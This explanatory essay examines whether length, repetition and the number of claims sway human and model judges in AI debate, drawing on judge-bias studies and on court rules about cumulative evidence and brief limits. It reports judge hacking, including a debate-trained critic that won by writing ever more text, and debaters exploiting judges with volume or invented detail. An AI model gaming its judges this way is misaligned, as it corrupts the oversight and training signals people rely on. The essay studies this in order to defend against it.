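# Limiting the Advantage of Length and Repetition in AI Debate and Model Judging

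## AI debate, model judges and the problem of volume

AI debate is a way of supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot easily check. Two systems argue against each other, and a judge, who may know much less than either of them, picks a winner. Suppose the question is whether a program is safe to release. One system answers in twelve words: "No. Line 212 deletes the old folder before the copy has finished." The other writes six hundred words in the program's favour. It praises the error messages, goes through the test results, and tells the judge three times, in different words, that the program makes a copy before it deletes anything. The judge has not read the code, finds the second case more thorough, and approves the release. But the first system was right, because the program starts the copy and then deletes the folder without waiting for the copy to finish.

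The longer case won for a reason unrelated to the code. If the verdict decides only one release, the harm is limited to that release, but if it also serves as a training signal, both systems learn that longer arguments win. Courts have a similar problem with lawyers, and they have rules to limit it. Whether such rules would work on AI systems depends on how judges make mistakes and how much the rules would hinder the side that is right.

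### Debate as proposed in 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In its simplest form, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries only to maximise its chance of winning. The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to reward whoever said "the most useful true thing".

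Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement changes what a sensible judge would conclude, and the exchange ends when one debater can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Honesty is the winning strategy only if that claim holds, and they present it as something to test in each setting.

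They also had a reason to think debates could be short. A full justification of an answer is a tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies. Long arguments are long mostly because they follow many branches, whereas a debate follows only the branch the two sides most want to dispute. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and Bob thinks she is wrong. Alice must give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, so Bob picks that half and Alice splits it again. After about thirty splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check without anyone listing the roughly fifty million primes.

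There is a theorem behind this. Replace the human with a fast algorithm H that reads a question q and some statements and returns yes or no. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob one reply y, Alice has a winning case when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = yes,

that is, when some statement of hers survives every reply Bob could make. More turns add more alternations of "there is" and "for all". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A fast judge on its own can settle only the far easier-looking class P.

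The theorem lets the mathematician choose the judge, but real judges already have habits, which may include favoring longer arguments.

### Training, or only a verdict

The 2018 proposal uses debate mainly to train AI systems. The debaters play against copies of themselves, and the verdicts serve as rewards. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate. Because human attention is limited, Irving and colleagues suggested training a second model to predict the human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.

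Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a current version of AI debate at Google DeepMind, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. One model plays two different roles, a proposer that solves a mathematics problem and a critic that reads the solution and attacks it. A weaker model, which stays fixed throughout training, reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether the proposer's answer is correct. If six votes go to the proposer, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

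Training of this kind reinforces whatever raises a debater's share of the votes. Sometimes that is better mathematics, but it can also be judge hacking, which means learning to win by exploiting the judge's errors. In early runs without a word limit, the critic hacked the judge by writing more and more until it won on almost every problem.

When people use debate only to reach a verdict, nobody's reward depends on the outcome and the debaters don't change. The prompts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) illustrate this set-up. Each debater must defend an assigned statement for three rounds, may not concede, and has a word limit. Assigning sides makes it easy to measure how often the judge finds the truth, but it departs from the original design, in which both debaters could defend the same answer and neither had to lie. A judge who favours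 length does harm in either use, but in training the harm compounds because the system in the next debate has already learned from the last one.

### Consultancy

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who has an even chance of being assigned to argue for the wrong answer. Consultancy is meant as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a system can earn approval by sounding right.

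In "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts", judges answered questions about short stories that only the experts could read. When the experts were people, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. When the expert was GPT-4, a 2023 model, judges' accuracy did not differ between the two.

Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, and consultants could write 1,500. If both had been capped at 750, debate judges would have read twice as much per round as consultancy judges, and it would have been unclear whether the opponent or the extra text helped. Judges also received a small penalty for each further round. Debates averaged 68% of the length of consultancies, so the gain from debate did not come from more reading.

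Comparing debate with consultancy may still make debate look better than it is. The 2024 paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested both protocols with models as judges. It notes that consultancy is probably easy to beat when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so it also includes open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

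### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that scores answers or decides debates. The usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes pairwise judging, in which the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, and scoring, in which it grades one answer alone. Either can include a reference solution for comparison. *JudgeStealer* (2026) adds listwise judging, which ranks a set of answers, and separates prompted judges from reward models. A reward model learns from examples of preferred and rejected answers to output a number, usually without an explanation. A prompted judge follows written instructions, so its owner can at least tell it to ignore length.

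Both scores and pairwise choices can be used for training. A score can serve directly as the reward. With pairwise choice, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an answer's average win rate against other answers to the same prompt, which takes roughly six times the training time. When Kenton and colleagues tried pairwise judging without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than it did a judge that saw a single solution, because the pairwise judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. A difference in length is easy to notice when two texts are side by side, but their result doesn't identify length as the cause.

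### More words, more points, or the same point again

"Volume" covers several things that a rule would have to treat differently.

A debater can make the same argument at greater length. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) defines this as using substantially more words and detail than the argument needs, which creates an impression of completeness. The impression misleads because people who have done the work usually do have more to say, and a judge who cannot check the work may rely on length instead. Judges often side with the longer text. It won about 74% of decided pairs in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), though it may have deserved some of those wins. However, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a strong bias in cheap judges and none in frontier ones.

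But debaters also need words to explain their points. In the example of the unsafe program, a judge could fairly ask how the copy can be unfinished if it starts first. Twelve words were too few, because it takes another sentence or two to explain that the copy runs in the background while the program moves on. Kenton and colleagues report the same problem with their own word limits, which leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

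Making more points differs from repeating one, since each point may be new. A known tactic in competitive debate is to raise more arguments than the other side can answer, then treat the unanswered ones as won. Refuting a one-line false claim often takes a paragraph. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of claims also matters outside competitions. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far it moved people's opinions, for both human and AI persuaders, and restricting the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. These conversations had one persuader and no opponent, so the results probably overstate how much making many claims would help in a debate.

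Irving and colleagues recognized this danger and proposed instructing judges that a debater wins by refuting just one of the opponent's points. This removes the reward for piling up weak claims. The rule works poorly when the truth depends on many weak clues that are convincing only together, as in a diagnosis from several symptoms. For such cases, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a debater loses over a weak clue only if they overstated their confidence in it. They also concede that judges may resist the rule and still believe a moving argument after a weaker one from the same debater has been refuted.

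Repetition adds neither explanation nor evidence, but a judge who hears a claim three times may count it as three reasons, or find it more believable because it has become familiar. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) gives cases in which repeating an assertion in a model's input changed the model's answer, though the results differed a good deal between models.

Repetition can also make models more accurate. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models the entire prompt twice. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 tests and fell significantly in none, while padding the prompt to the same length with full stops had no effect. They attribute the gain to the fact that a language model reads from left to right, so it can interpret the early words in light of the later ones only when the prompt is repeated. The benefit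 nearly vanished when the models reasoned step by step before answering, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. The finding also applies only partly to debate, because repeating the whole prompt favours neither side, whereas a debater repeats only its own case. But a judge can still miss something on first reading, so in a long debate it may help to remind the judge of a point that the opponent has dodged.

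In practice the categories overlap. Zheng and colleagues tested judges by taking an answer with a five-item list, rewording every item without adding information, and putting the reworded list in front of the original. The resulting ten-item answer was longer and repeated itself, and a careless judge would have credited it with twice as many points.

### The analogy with courts

Irving and colleagues already saw legal argument as a useful model for AI debate, because experts in court explain technical matters to judges and jurors who lack their expertise. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe took the comparison further in a post on debate and evidence law. American courts presume that relevant evidence is admissible, and most of evidence law consists of exceptions. O'Keefe argues that many of these exceptions exist because fact-finders, usually jurors, are fallible. Jurors may read too much into a person's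 character or past convictions, for example, so the rules restrict evidence of both. A broader rule lets courts exclude relevant evidence for reasons that include misleading the jury and needlessly repeating other evidence.

O'Keefe therefore suggested that developers could train debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or that a mediator could remove arguments that break the rules before the final judge sees them. The second idea copies the division of labour in a jury trial, where the judge rules on what evidence is admissible and the jury decides the facts.

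A commenter under the post questioned whether the rules of evidence have evolved towards truth. The rules may have come to serve the legal system's other purposes, and the people who changed them may have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad decisions. O'Keefe replied that truth is the rules' stated goal, and that it explains both the low bar for admitting evidence and most of the exceptions. According to O'Keefe, other parts of the legal system mostly serve the other goals. For example, time limits on bringing a case serve finality, and the high standard of proof in criminal trials reflects a preference for punishing too little over punishing too much. O'Keefe acknowledged that a few rules of evidence also serve other goals, such as the privilege that protects what clients tell their lawyers, but noted that courts read these rules narrowly because they get in the way of truth.

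That is a good answer about what the rules are for, but it does not address the commenter's other worry, that rule-makers who sincerely wanted the truth could still have misjudged what misleads a jury. Even a rule that is right about jurors will help a model judge only if the model makes the same mistake they do. Unlike courts, AI researchers can test for that mistake by putting the same case before the same model many times, with and without the repeated point, and comparing the verdicts.

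Three rules modeled on court procedure address volume directly. A word budget sets the same cap on how much text each side may show the judge. Under an exclusion rule, a screener removes cumulative points, meaning those that add nothing to what the judge has already received. A fixed rebuttal turn guarantees each side a chance to answer the other and usually bars new arguments, so that neither side can hold back a claim until the other can no longer reply.

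## How much length sways a judge

A word budget restricts the debater who is right as well as the one who is wrong, so it is justified only if writing more helps debaters win. In some published experiments model judges clearly favour the longer text, and in others they score it lower. These experiments used different models and different methods, and each method can make some other effect look like a preference about length.

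### Counting wins

The easiest measure is how often the longer of two texts wins. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, from November 2026, applied it to news summaries. Four open-weight models each summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four model judges compared the summaries two at a time in both orders, giving 2,400 verdicts per judge. When a judge named a winner, it chose the longer summary 74% of the time. In those pairs, the winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than the losers.

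The study also gives a correlation of about 0.25 between the difference in length and the verdict, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A two-word lead and a forty-word lead count equally toward the 74% win rate, but the correlation also depends on whether bigger leads win more often. If every lead had been the same size, a 74% win rate would have given a correlation of 0.48, the share of wins minus the share of losses. The actual correlation is lower, which suggests that the leads varied a good deal in size and that the biggest ones did not win proportionately more often.

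To remove the difference in length, the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. When asked for a word count, the models came within 10% of the target on only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model. So a program counted the words and reported the error, and the model rewrote its summary until it fit. The longer summary's average lead shrank to about one word, and its share of wins fell from 74% to 57%. The correlation fell less, from 0.25 to 0.16, because the size of the typical lead, whether one word or fourteen, doesn't affect a correlation.

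A judge is unlikely to choose a summary for being one word longer. The researchers attribute the remaining preference mostly to content, and the slightly longer summary may have included one more fact. The other 17 points, the fall from 74% to 57%, may also partly reflect content, because cutting a summary removes facts as well as words. The four summarisers also differed in how much they wrote. If the wordier models were also the better ones, their wins would look like a preference for length. The study had no human ratings to separate these explanations.

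Matching the lengths did not make the judges reliable either. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries of equal length, the judges reversed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. In those cases their choice was based on position. The researchers suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't detect much difference in quality. Length could work the same way, which would make it most influential when the summaries are close in quality.

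These results also come from inexpensive or open-weight judges, such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found no such bias in frontier judges, so the 74% figure may not apply to the best judges of late 2026.

### Checking the verdicts against correct answers

A judge deserves no blame for choosing the longer text when the longer text is better. If researchers know which answer in each pair is correct, they can allow for this. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, define length bias as

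LB = accuracy when the correct answer is longer − accuracy when the correct answer is shorter.

A judge that ignores length should do equally well whether the correct answer is longer or shorter, which gives an LB of zero. A positive LB means the judge does better when the correct answer is longer.

Suppose a judge compares 300 pairs of answers. In 200 of them the correct answer is longer, and the judge picks it 170 times, or 85%. In the other 100 the correct answer is shorter, and the judge picks it 60 times, or 60%. Then LB = 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

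This would barely show in a count of wins. The judge picks the longer answer 210 times, 170 rightly and 40 wrongly, so the longer answer wins 70% of the pairs. With a perfect judge it would win 67%, because it is correct in 200 of the 300 pairs. Likewise, if the longer Guardian summary really was the better one in 74% of pairs, a perfect judge would have picked it 74% of the time, the same result that looks like a strong bias.

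The judge's overall accuracy also hides the problem. It is right in 230 of 300 pairs, or 77%, but only because the correct answer is usually the longer one. In a debate, the side that is wrong can choose to write more. If it learns to do so every time, the judge's accuracy will fall to 60%, its rate on pairs where the wrong answer is longer.

LB also has weaknesses. The pairs in which the shorter answer is correct may be harder to judge. For example, the mistake in a long wrong answer may be in the middle of a derivation, where even a judge with no length bias would miss it. LB requires knowing which answer is correct, and Zou and colleagues use human preferences as a substitute. If the human raters favored long answers too, they would share some of the judge's mistakes, and LB would be too low.

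### Adding words and cutting them

A padding test doesn't require a list of correct answers. The researcher adds words with no new content to an argument and checks whether the judge now prefers the padded version. In a truncation test, the researcher cuts a good answer short, and the judge should prefer the complete one.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran both tests on five judge models from 2024 and 2025. For the padding test, a model wrote short answers to 50 questions and then expanded them from an average of 64 words to 178. The correct verdict was supposed to be a tie. Each judge's score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

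The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported negative scores for all five judges and concluded that current models prefer concise answers. But in 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer that was meant to be an expansion was shorter than the original. The later version scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer, and three of the five scores became positive.

| Judge | First version | Later version | Rough estimate for the 34 pairs with a longer expansion |
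|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.65 |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.09 |

The last column is an estimate that appears in neither version. It is calculated from the other two columns, assuming the judges' verdicts stayed about the same between versions. The first version seems to have counted the 16 reversed pairs with the wrong sign, and the later one counts them with the right sign. Averaging the two scores therefore cancels those pairs and leaves only the other 34. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores average 0.08 over all 50 pairs, which is equivalent to 0.12 over the 34. The estimate is least reliable for GPT-4o, whose verdicts on another set of questions changed the most between versions.

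On the same assumption, four of the five judges chose the longer answer in all or nearly all of the 16 reversed pairs. That may have been the right choice, since an "expansion" that is shorter than its original may well have dropped something useful. If so, the positive scores in the later version come mostly from judges marking down incomplete answers. The real expansions had at most a modest effect on four judges, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored them much lower.

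Without this estimate, the later version shows three judges favouring longer answers and little evidence of any preference in the other two. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one. Chance could easily produce that difference, unless nearly all the other verdicts were ties. The score also rose to +0.06 when the prompt required step-by-step reasoning, so even its sign isn't fixed.

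A tie is not obviously the correct verdict either. A judge can fairly mark the longer answer down if the extra 114 words are filler that wastes the reader's time, but that answer deserves to win if they include a helpful example. Soumik concedes that the test doesn't separate length from the quality of the added text. Four of the five judges also generally preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, so a padding test should keep the layout the same.

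For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length, always at the end of a sentence. In the later version, the judges preferred the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. This rules out a blanket preference for short answers. Soumik takes it as a sign that the judges respond to quality and not to length alone, but a judge that always chose the longer text would score 100%, so a truncation test alone cannot detect a judge that favours length.

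### More words or more information

Longer answers may win because they contain more information, as Hu, Song and colleagues argued in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024). They used an earlier generation of judges, mainly a November 2023 preview version of GPT-4, so their figures are out of date, but their argument doesn't depend on that model.

They propose that the quality a judge sees in an answer z to an instruction x has two parts:

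Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x).

D is desirability, which covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. H is "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much information the answer contains that the instruction did not already determine.

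One test compared GPT-4's ordinary answers to 805 everyday instructions with answers it wrote in other styles. An answer in the ordinary style would win half the time. Answers won more often than that when the prompt asked for detail, and less often when it asked for brevity. Length alone did not help. Adding broad, unrelated detail lowered the win rate, as did giving the same answer three times. Asking for relevance and logic as well as detail raised the win rate to 70%.

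Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects verdicts mainly by adding information. Length bias is a preference for longer text beyond what its content justifies, so if they are right, much of the advantage found by counting how often longer answers win isn't bias. Someone who wants a thorough explanation is well served by a judge that rewards thoroughness, and limiting length would then make that judge's verdicts worse.

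But entropy does not depend on whether the information is true or whether anybody needed it. In one of the paper's own examples, the instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 575 words about what makes a tweet offensive, while people preferred a much shorter one, even though the long answer had plenty of information mass. The theory is also hard to refute, because whenever a longer answer loses, one can attribute the loss to lower desirability.

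Zou and colleagues studied the case that matters most for debate, in which the more informative answer is wrong. Their judges are vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park, given a picture that showed a bench but no name. One answer was that the name wasn't visible, and the other gave a name supposedly carved on the bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, recognised that the picture did not show the name.

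To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the picture. They calculated the same gap as LB, with "more informative" in place of "longer". On one benchmark, GPT-4o as a judge was 59 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer was the more informative one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 41 points more accurate. These gaps were consistently larger than the corresponding gaps for length. When the researchers equalised the lengths of the answers, GPT-4o's gap fell to 45 points and Gemini's to 34. Across four judges and two benchmarks, equalising the lengths removed between about a sixth and two fifths of the gap.

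The benchmark overstated these judges' accuracy because the wrong answer was the more informative one in only 32% of its pairs. Overall accuracy was above 65%, but it fell to about 55%, only slightly better than guessing, when the researchers made the wrong answer more informative in half of the pairs. The judges also made little use of the pictures. Removing them lowered accuracy on this benchmark by less than three percentage points and strengthened the preference for informative answers.

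These experiments involve pictures and single answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to debates in text. Still, a debate judge who has never read the source is in much the same position as a judge that ignores the picture. Both can see how detailed a claim is but not whether it is true, and a debater who is free to invent things can always add more detail. That weakens Hu and colleagues' defence of long answers. It also limits what a word budget can achieve, because a false detail, such as the wrong name for a park, takes only a few words.

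Two texts of the same length can give different information, even when every claim is honest. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, the judges also compared the length-matched summaries on four qualities. Under the study's most stable procedure, swapping the order of the two summaries still changed about 43% of verdicts on informativeness but only 4% on fluency. The judges had trouble deciding which summary's facts mattered more.

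### People judging a debate

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, an October 2026 study from Brown University, tested human judges on whole debates. The researchers took four detective stories with known solutions and had language models argue over two suspects, one guilty and one innocent. In each six-turn debate, both sides presented the facts, then accused their suspects, then rebutted each other.

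The researchers next rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal and left the other side's turns unchanged. Some versions were longer, some used technical jargon, some contained logical fallacies, and some kept returning to one early fact, a technique that exploits anchoring. The rewritten side accused the culprit in half the cases and the innocent rival in the other half, so a shift towards that side would be a response to the technique and not to the truth. Each of 369 people read one of 68 debates, without seeing the original story, and chose a side. They earned an extra 50 cents for choosing correctly.

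Readers chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker had the rewritten turns, and 50% of the time when the second speaker had them. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the study's estimate of how far the techniques move readers towards the side that uses them. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the overall effect is unlikely to be chance.

But the unaltered debates fit this estimate poorly. Of the 72 people who read one, 71% chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker had the rewritten turns. Compared with an unaltered debate, rewriting helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all, whereas the study's formula assumes that both gain equally. With only 72 readers, the mismatch may be chance, or speaking first may already have been such an advantage that rewriting added little.

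The estimated shift for the longer versions alone was 11.1 points, the largest of the four techniques. But only 72 people read those debates, and the interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, so the result is not statistically significant on its own. The study found no evidence that the techniques differ in strength.

Even a firm estimate would not have shown that people reward padding, because the longer versions added a second reason for the same conclusion. In one story, a necklace disappears during a party. The main argument against Fiona Duncan, the culprit, is that her pointed heels could have left marks in the bedroom carpet. The longer version adds that she had a purse and went to a washroom from which the necklace was visible. The longer case against Colonel Barrow, who is innocent, adds that he wore a baggy suit with large pockets. One reader of a longer version wrongly sided with the colonel's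 accuser "because it highlights the colonel's baggy suit with large pockets", which is a response to the added argument rather than to length.

The researchers' selection of debates also pushes the estimate up. They showed each rewritten debate to six model judges and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The longer versions that passed moved about one and a half of the six models on average. The 11.1 points therefore describe speeches that had already swayed at least one model, and a typical long speech would probably have a smaller effect. The filter is still somewhat realistic for debate as a training method, because training also selects for whatever moves the judge.

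Readers seldom recognised which side had been rewritten and how. Extra length was the easiest technique to identify, but only 21% of those who read a longer version named both the side and the technique. Noticing may help, since across all the rewritten debates, readers who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But readers were asked about bias only after giving their verdict, so some may have identified the rewritten side because they already found it unconvincing.

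Psychologists studied how the number of arguments affects persuasion long before AI debate. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, for a new compulsory exam. Students who thought the exam would not affect them agreed more after reading nine arguments than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who expected to sit the exam found nine strong arguments more convincing than three, but nine weak ones less convincing than three.

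Petty and Cacioppo's explanation is that people count arguments when they have little motivation to think about them. The Brown study cannot show whether its readers did this, because every longer version added a relevant reason that a careful reader might also have found persuasive. An experiment that added only weak reasons could distinguish counting from careful reading. In Petty and Cacioppo's wider theory, careful thought takes ability as well as motivation. A person judging whether an AI system is safe should have plenty of motivation, but may still count arguments if they lack the knowledge to tell strong ones from weak ones.

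## Why courts limit volume

Courts limit length and exclude repeated evidence mainly to save time and money, rather than to protect jurors, who often have to choose between arguments they lack the knowledge to check. Some other court rules do guard against bad reasoning, but because the main purpose of these two is different, they are weaker models for AI debate than they first appear.

The best-known punishment for writing too much comes from Mylward v Weldon (1596), a case in the English Court of Chancery. The plaintiff's son, Richard Mylward, admitted writing a reply of 120 sheets. The judge, Lord Keeper Egerton, thought the relevant matter would have fitted on 16. His order, reprinted in The Laboratorium's *Lawyers Never Learn* (2011), required the warden of the Fleet prison to cut a hole in the middle of the document, put Mylward's head through it, and lead him round Westminster Hall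 while the courts were sitting. Mylward also had to stay in prison until he paid £10 to the Queen and 20 nobles (about £6 13s) to the defendant, according to Suesspicious Minds' *350 pages* (2015).

The story is genuine. In *A Modest Replication to a Lengthy Discourse* (1980), the legal historian Morris Arnold traces it to a printed collection of Chancery records. Lowering the Bar's *Such an Abuse [of the Page Limitations] Is Not in Any Sort* (2013) quotes a popular version from a 1966 history, which wrongly places it under James I, who did not become king of England until 1603. Egerton complained that most of the document was irrelevant. Nothing in the quoted order suggests that he feared it would mislead him, and the payment to the defendant looks like compensation for having to deal with it.

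### Repeated evidence

In American federal courts, Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if certain drawbacks substantially outweigh its probative value (its power to make a disputed fact more or less likely). These drawbacks are unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasting time and "needlessly presenting cumulative evidence". This wording took effect in December 2011 (Justia, *2013 US Code*, 2013) and is still in force.

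Rule 403 favours letting evidence in. A judge may exclude evidence only if its drawbacks, such as delay, greatly outweigh its value, so the jury hears testimony that is worth roughly the time it takes. *Rule 403 "Balancing"*, a chapter of an evidence treatise, calls the rule biased towards admission for this reason. Even when the drawbacks greatly outweigh the value, the judge may still let the evidence in.

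Evidence can be relevant and still add little. Suppose a driver denies running a red light, and the jury starts at even odds. Each witness is four times as likely to report a red light when the light was red as when it wasn't. After one witness reports a red light, the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the witnesses are independent, a second such report raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, a third to 64 to 1, or 98.5%, and a fourth to 256 to 1, or 99.6%. The fourth witness is as reliable as the first but raises the probability by only about one percentage point. A witness who only repeats what the first one told him doesn't change it at all.

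Lawyers would probably call the second witness corroborative and the fourth cumulative. To make that distinction, the judge has to guess how much the jury already believes the earlier witnesses. If the jurors suspect that the first three are friends of the plaintiff, the fourth could decide the case. Kooker (2023) argues in *An Epistemological Argument Against Federal Rule of Evidence 403's Cumulative Evidence Clause* that judges should not make this assessment. Kooker accepts that judges may control prejudicial, misleading or time-wasting evidence, but regards judgments about cumulativeness as guesswork that may keep important evidence from the jury and deprive the parties of an accurate verdict. Kooker would narrow or abolish the clause, and expects that this would not significantly harm trials. That seems plausible, since judges could still exclude evidence for wasting time.

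Virginia's *Rule 2:403*, by contrast, lets a judge exclude evidence for being needlessly cumulative without finding that its drawbacks substantially outweigh its value. The word "needlessly" still leaves the judge some discretion.

Rule 611(a) gives federal trial judges broader power over how and in what order the parties question witnesses and present evidence. *Possible Amendment to Rule 611(a)* (Capra, 2021) lists the rule's three aims: finding the truth, avoiding wasted time, and protecting witnesses from harassment or undue embarrassment. The judge's control must be "reasonable", but the rule has no formula like Rule 403's. The treatise chapter *Judicial Control of Trial* explains that this power includes deciding whether a witness tells a story freely or answers specific questions.

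Some judges also give each side a fixed number of hours for the whole trial, an arrangement lawyers call a chess clock. Each side can then decide whether a fourth witness is worth the time, so the judge doesn't have to guess. But in Flaminio v. Honda (1984), a federal appeals court disapproved of rigid hour limits, partly because they made everyone preoccupied with the clock, and the lawyers and judge in that trial had spent time arguing over how much was left. A judge can extend the limit if the evidence turns out to need longer.

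### Limits on written argument

American appeal judges rely heavily on briefs, the parties' written arguments. The side that lost in the lower court, called the appellant, files first. The other side, the appellee, responds, and the appellant may then reply. Rule 32 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure limits a principal brief to 13,000 words and a reply brief to 6,500. A party may instead follow page limits of 30 for a principal brief and 15 for a reply.

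The rule also regulates type because lawyers used computers to get around the old 50-page limit by fitting more and more words on a page. A rules committee quoted in Duane Morris' *A Few Words About Word Limits* said the limit had become "virtually meaningless". The standard typeface must now be at least 14-point and in a plain style. A First Circuit notice (2016) exempts some parts of a brief from the limit, including the cover page, table of contents, list of citations and signatures.

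The 13,000-word limit owes little to research on how judges read, so it offers little guidance for choosing a word budget for AI debaters. *"Too Many Notes"?* (Sisk and Heise, 2015) describes the dispute that preceded the limit. In 1998 the courts replaced the 50-page limit with one of 14,000 words. In 2014 a committee proposed cutting this to 12,500, arguing that its predecessors had wrongly assumed 280 words to a page when real briefs had about 250. Judge Frank Easterbrook, a member of the 1998 committee, replied that there had been no such mistake, and that the figure came from a count of Supreme Court briefs and an earlier rule of his own court. The ABA Council of Appellate Lawyers objected that the committee had not identified any problem with the existing length. The courts settled on 13,000 in 2016.

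Rule 32(e) lets an appeals court accept longer briefs, either through a local rule or by an order in a particular case. The committee expected courts to allow them in complex cases, such as when a party has to explain an unusual amount of background or answer several opposing briefs. Several courts, including the Ninth Circuit, have kept the old 14,000-word limit through local rules.

A symmetric word budget gives both debaters the same amount, but appeal courts set the length of each document by its job. Each side's principal brief may run to 13,000 words, and the appellant may also file a reply of 6,500, for a total of 19,500. When both sides appeal, the appellee's first brief has to attack one part of the lower court's decision and defend another, and the 2016 amendments, published by U.S. Courts, allow it 15,300 words. The appellant's second brief also has two jobs and may run to 13,000.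 In total, the appellant then has 26,000 words and the appellee 21,800.

### Hearing time and the last word

Appeal courts usually divide hearing time equally between the sides. In the US Supreme Court each side normally gets half an hour, and a party that wants more has to ask in advance and explain why. The side bringing the appeal speaks first and may save some of its time for rebuttal. Equal time doesn't guarantee that both sides can present the same amount of argument, because the judges interrupt with questions. A lawyer whose case troubles them may spend most of the half hour answering, which is probably more useful than giving a prepared speech.

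The appellant also has the last word in writing, so courts normally refuse to consider an argument that first appears in a reply brief. Without that rule, an appellant could hold back a weak but attractive argument until the appellee had no chance to expose its weakness. Judges have to decide whether an argument is new or a fair answer to something the appellee raised. This can be hard to tell, since a good answer often needs a fact or a precedent that the first brief had no reason to mention.

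The main exception is that a judge may permit a further reply. In Beaird v. Seagate Technology (1998), a federal appeals court held that when a party's reply contains new material, the trial judge must either let the other side respond or decide the case without relying on that material.

### Pleadings in England, and arbitration

Since 2009, England's Commercial Court has had a much tighter limit of 25 pages for statements of case, the documents in which parties set out their claims and defences. Parties may exceed it only exceptionally, for good reason and with the court's permission. Mondaq's *Pleadings please please tell me now is there something I should know* explains that an English statement of case should contain only the facts that a party would have to prove, without evidence, legal argument or rhetoric.

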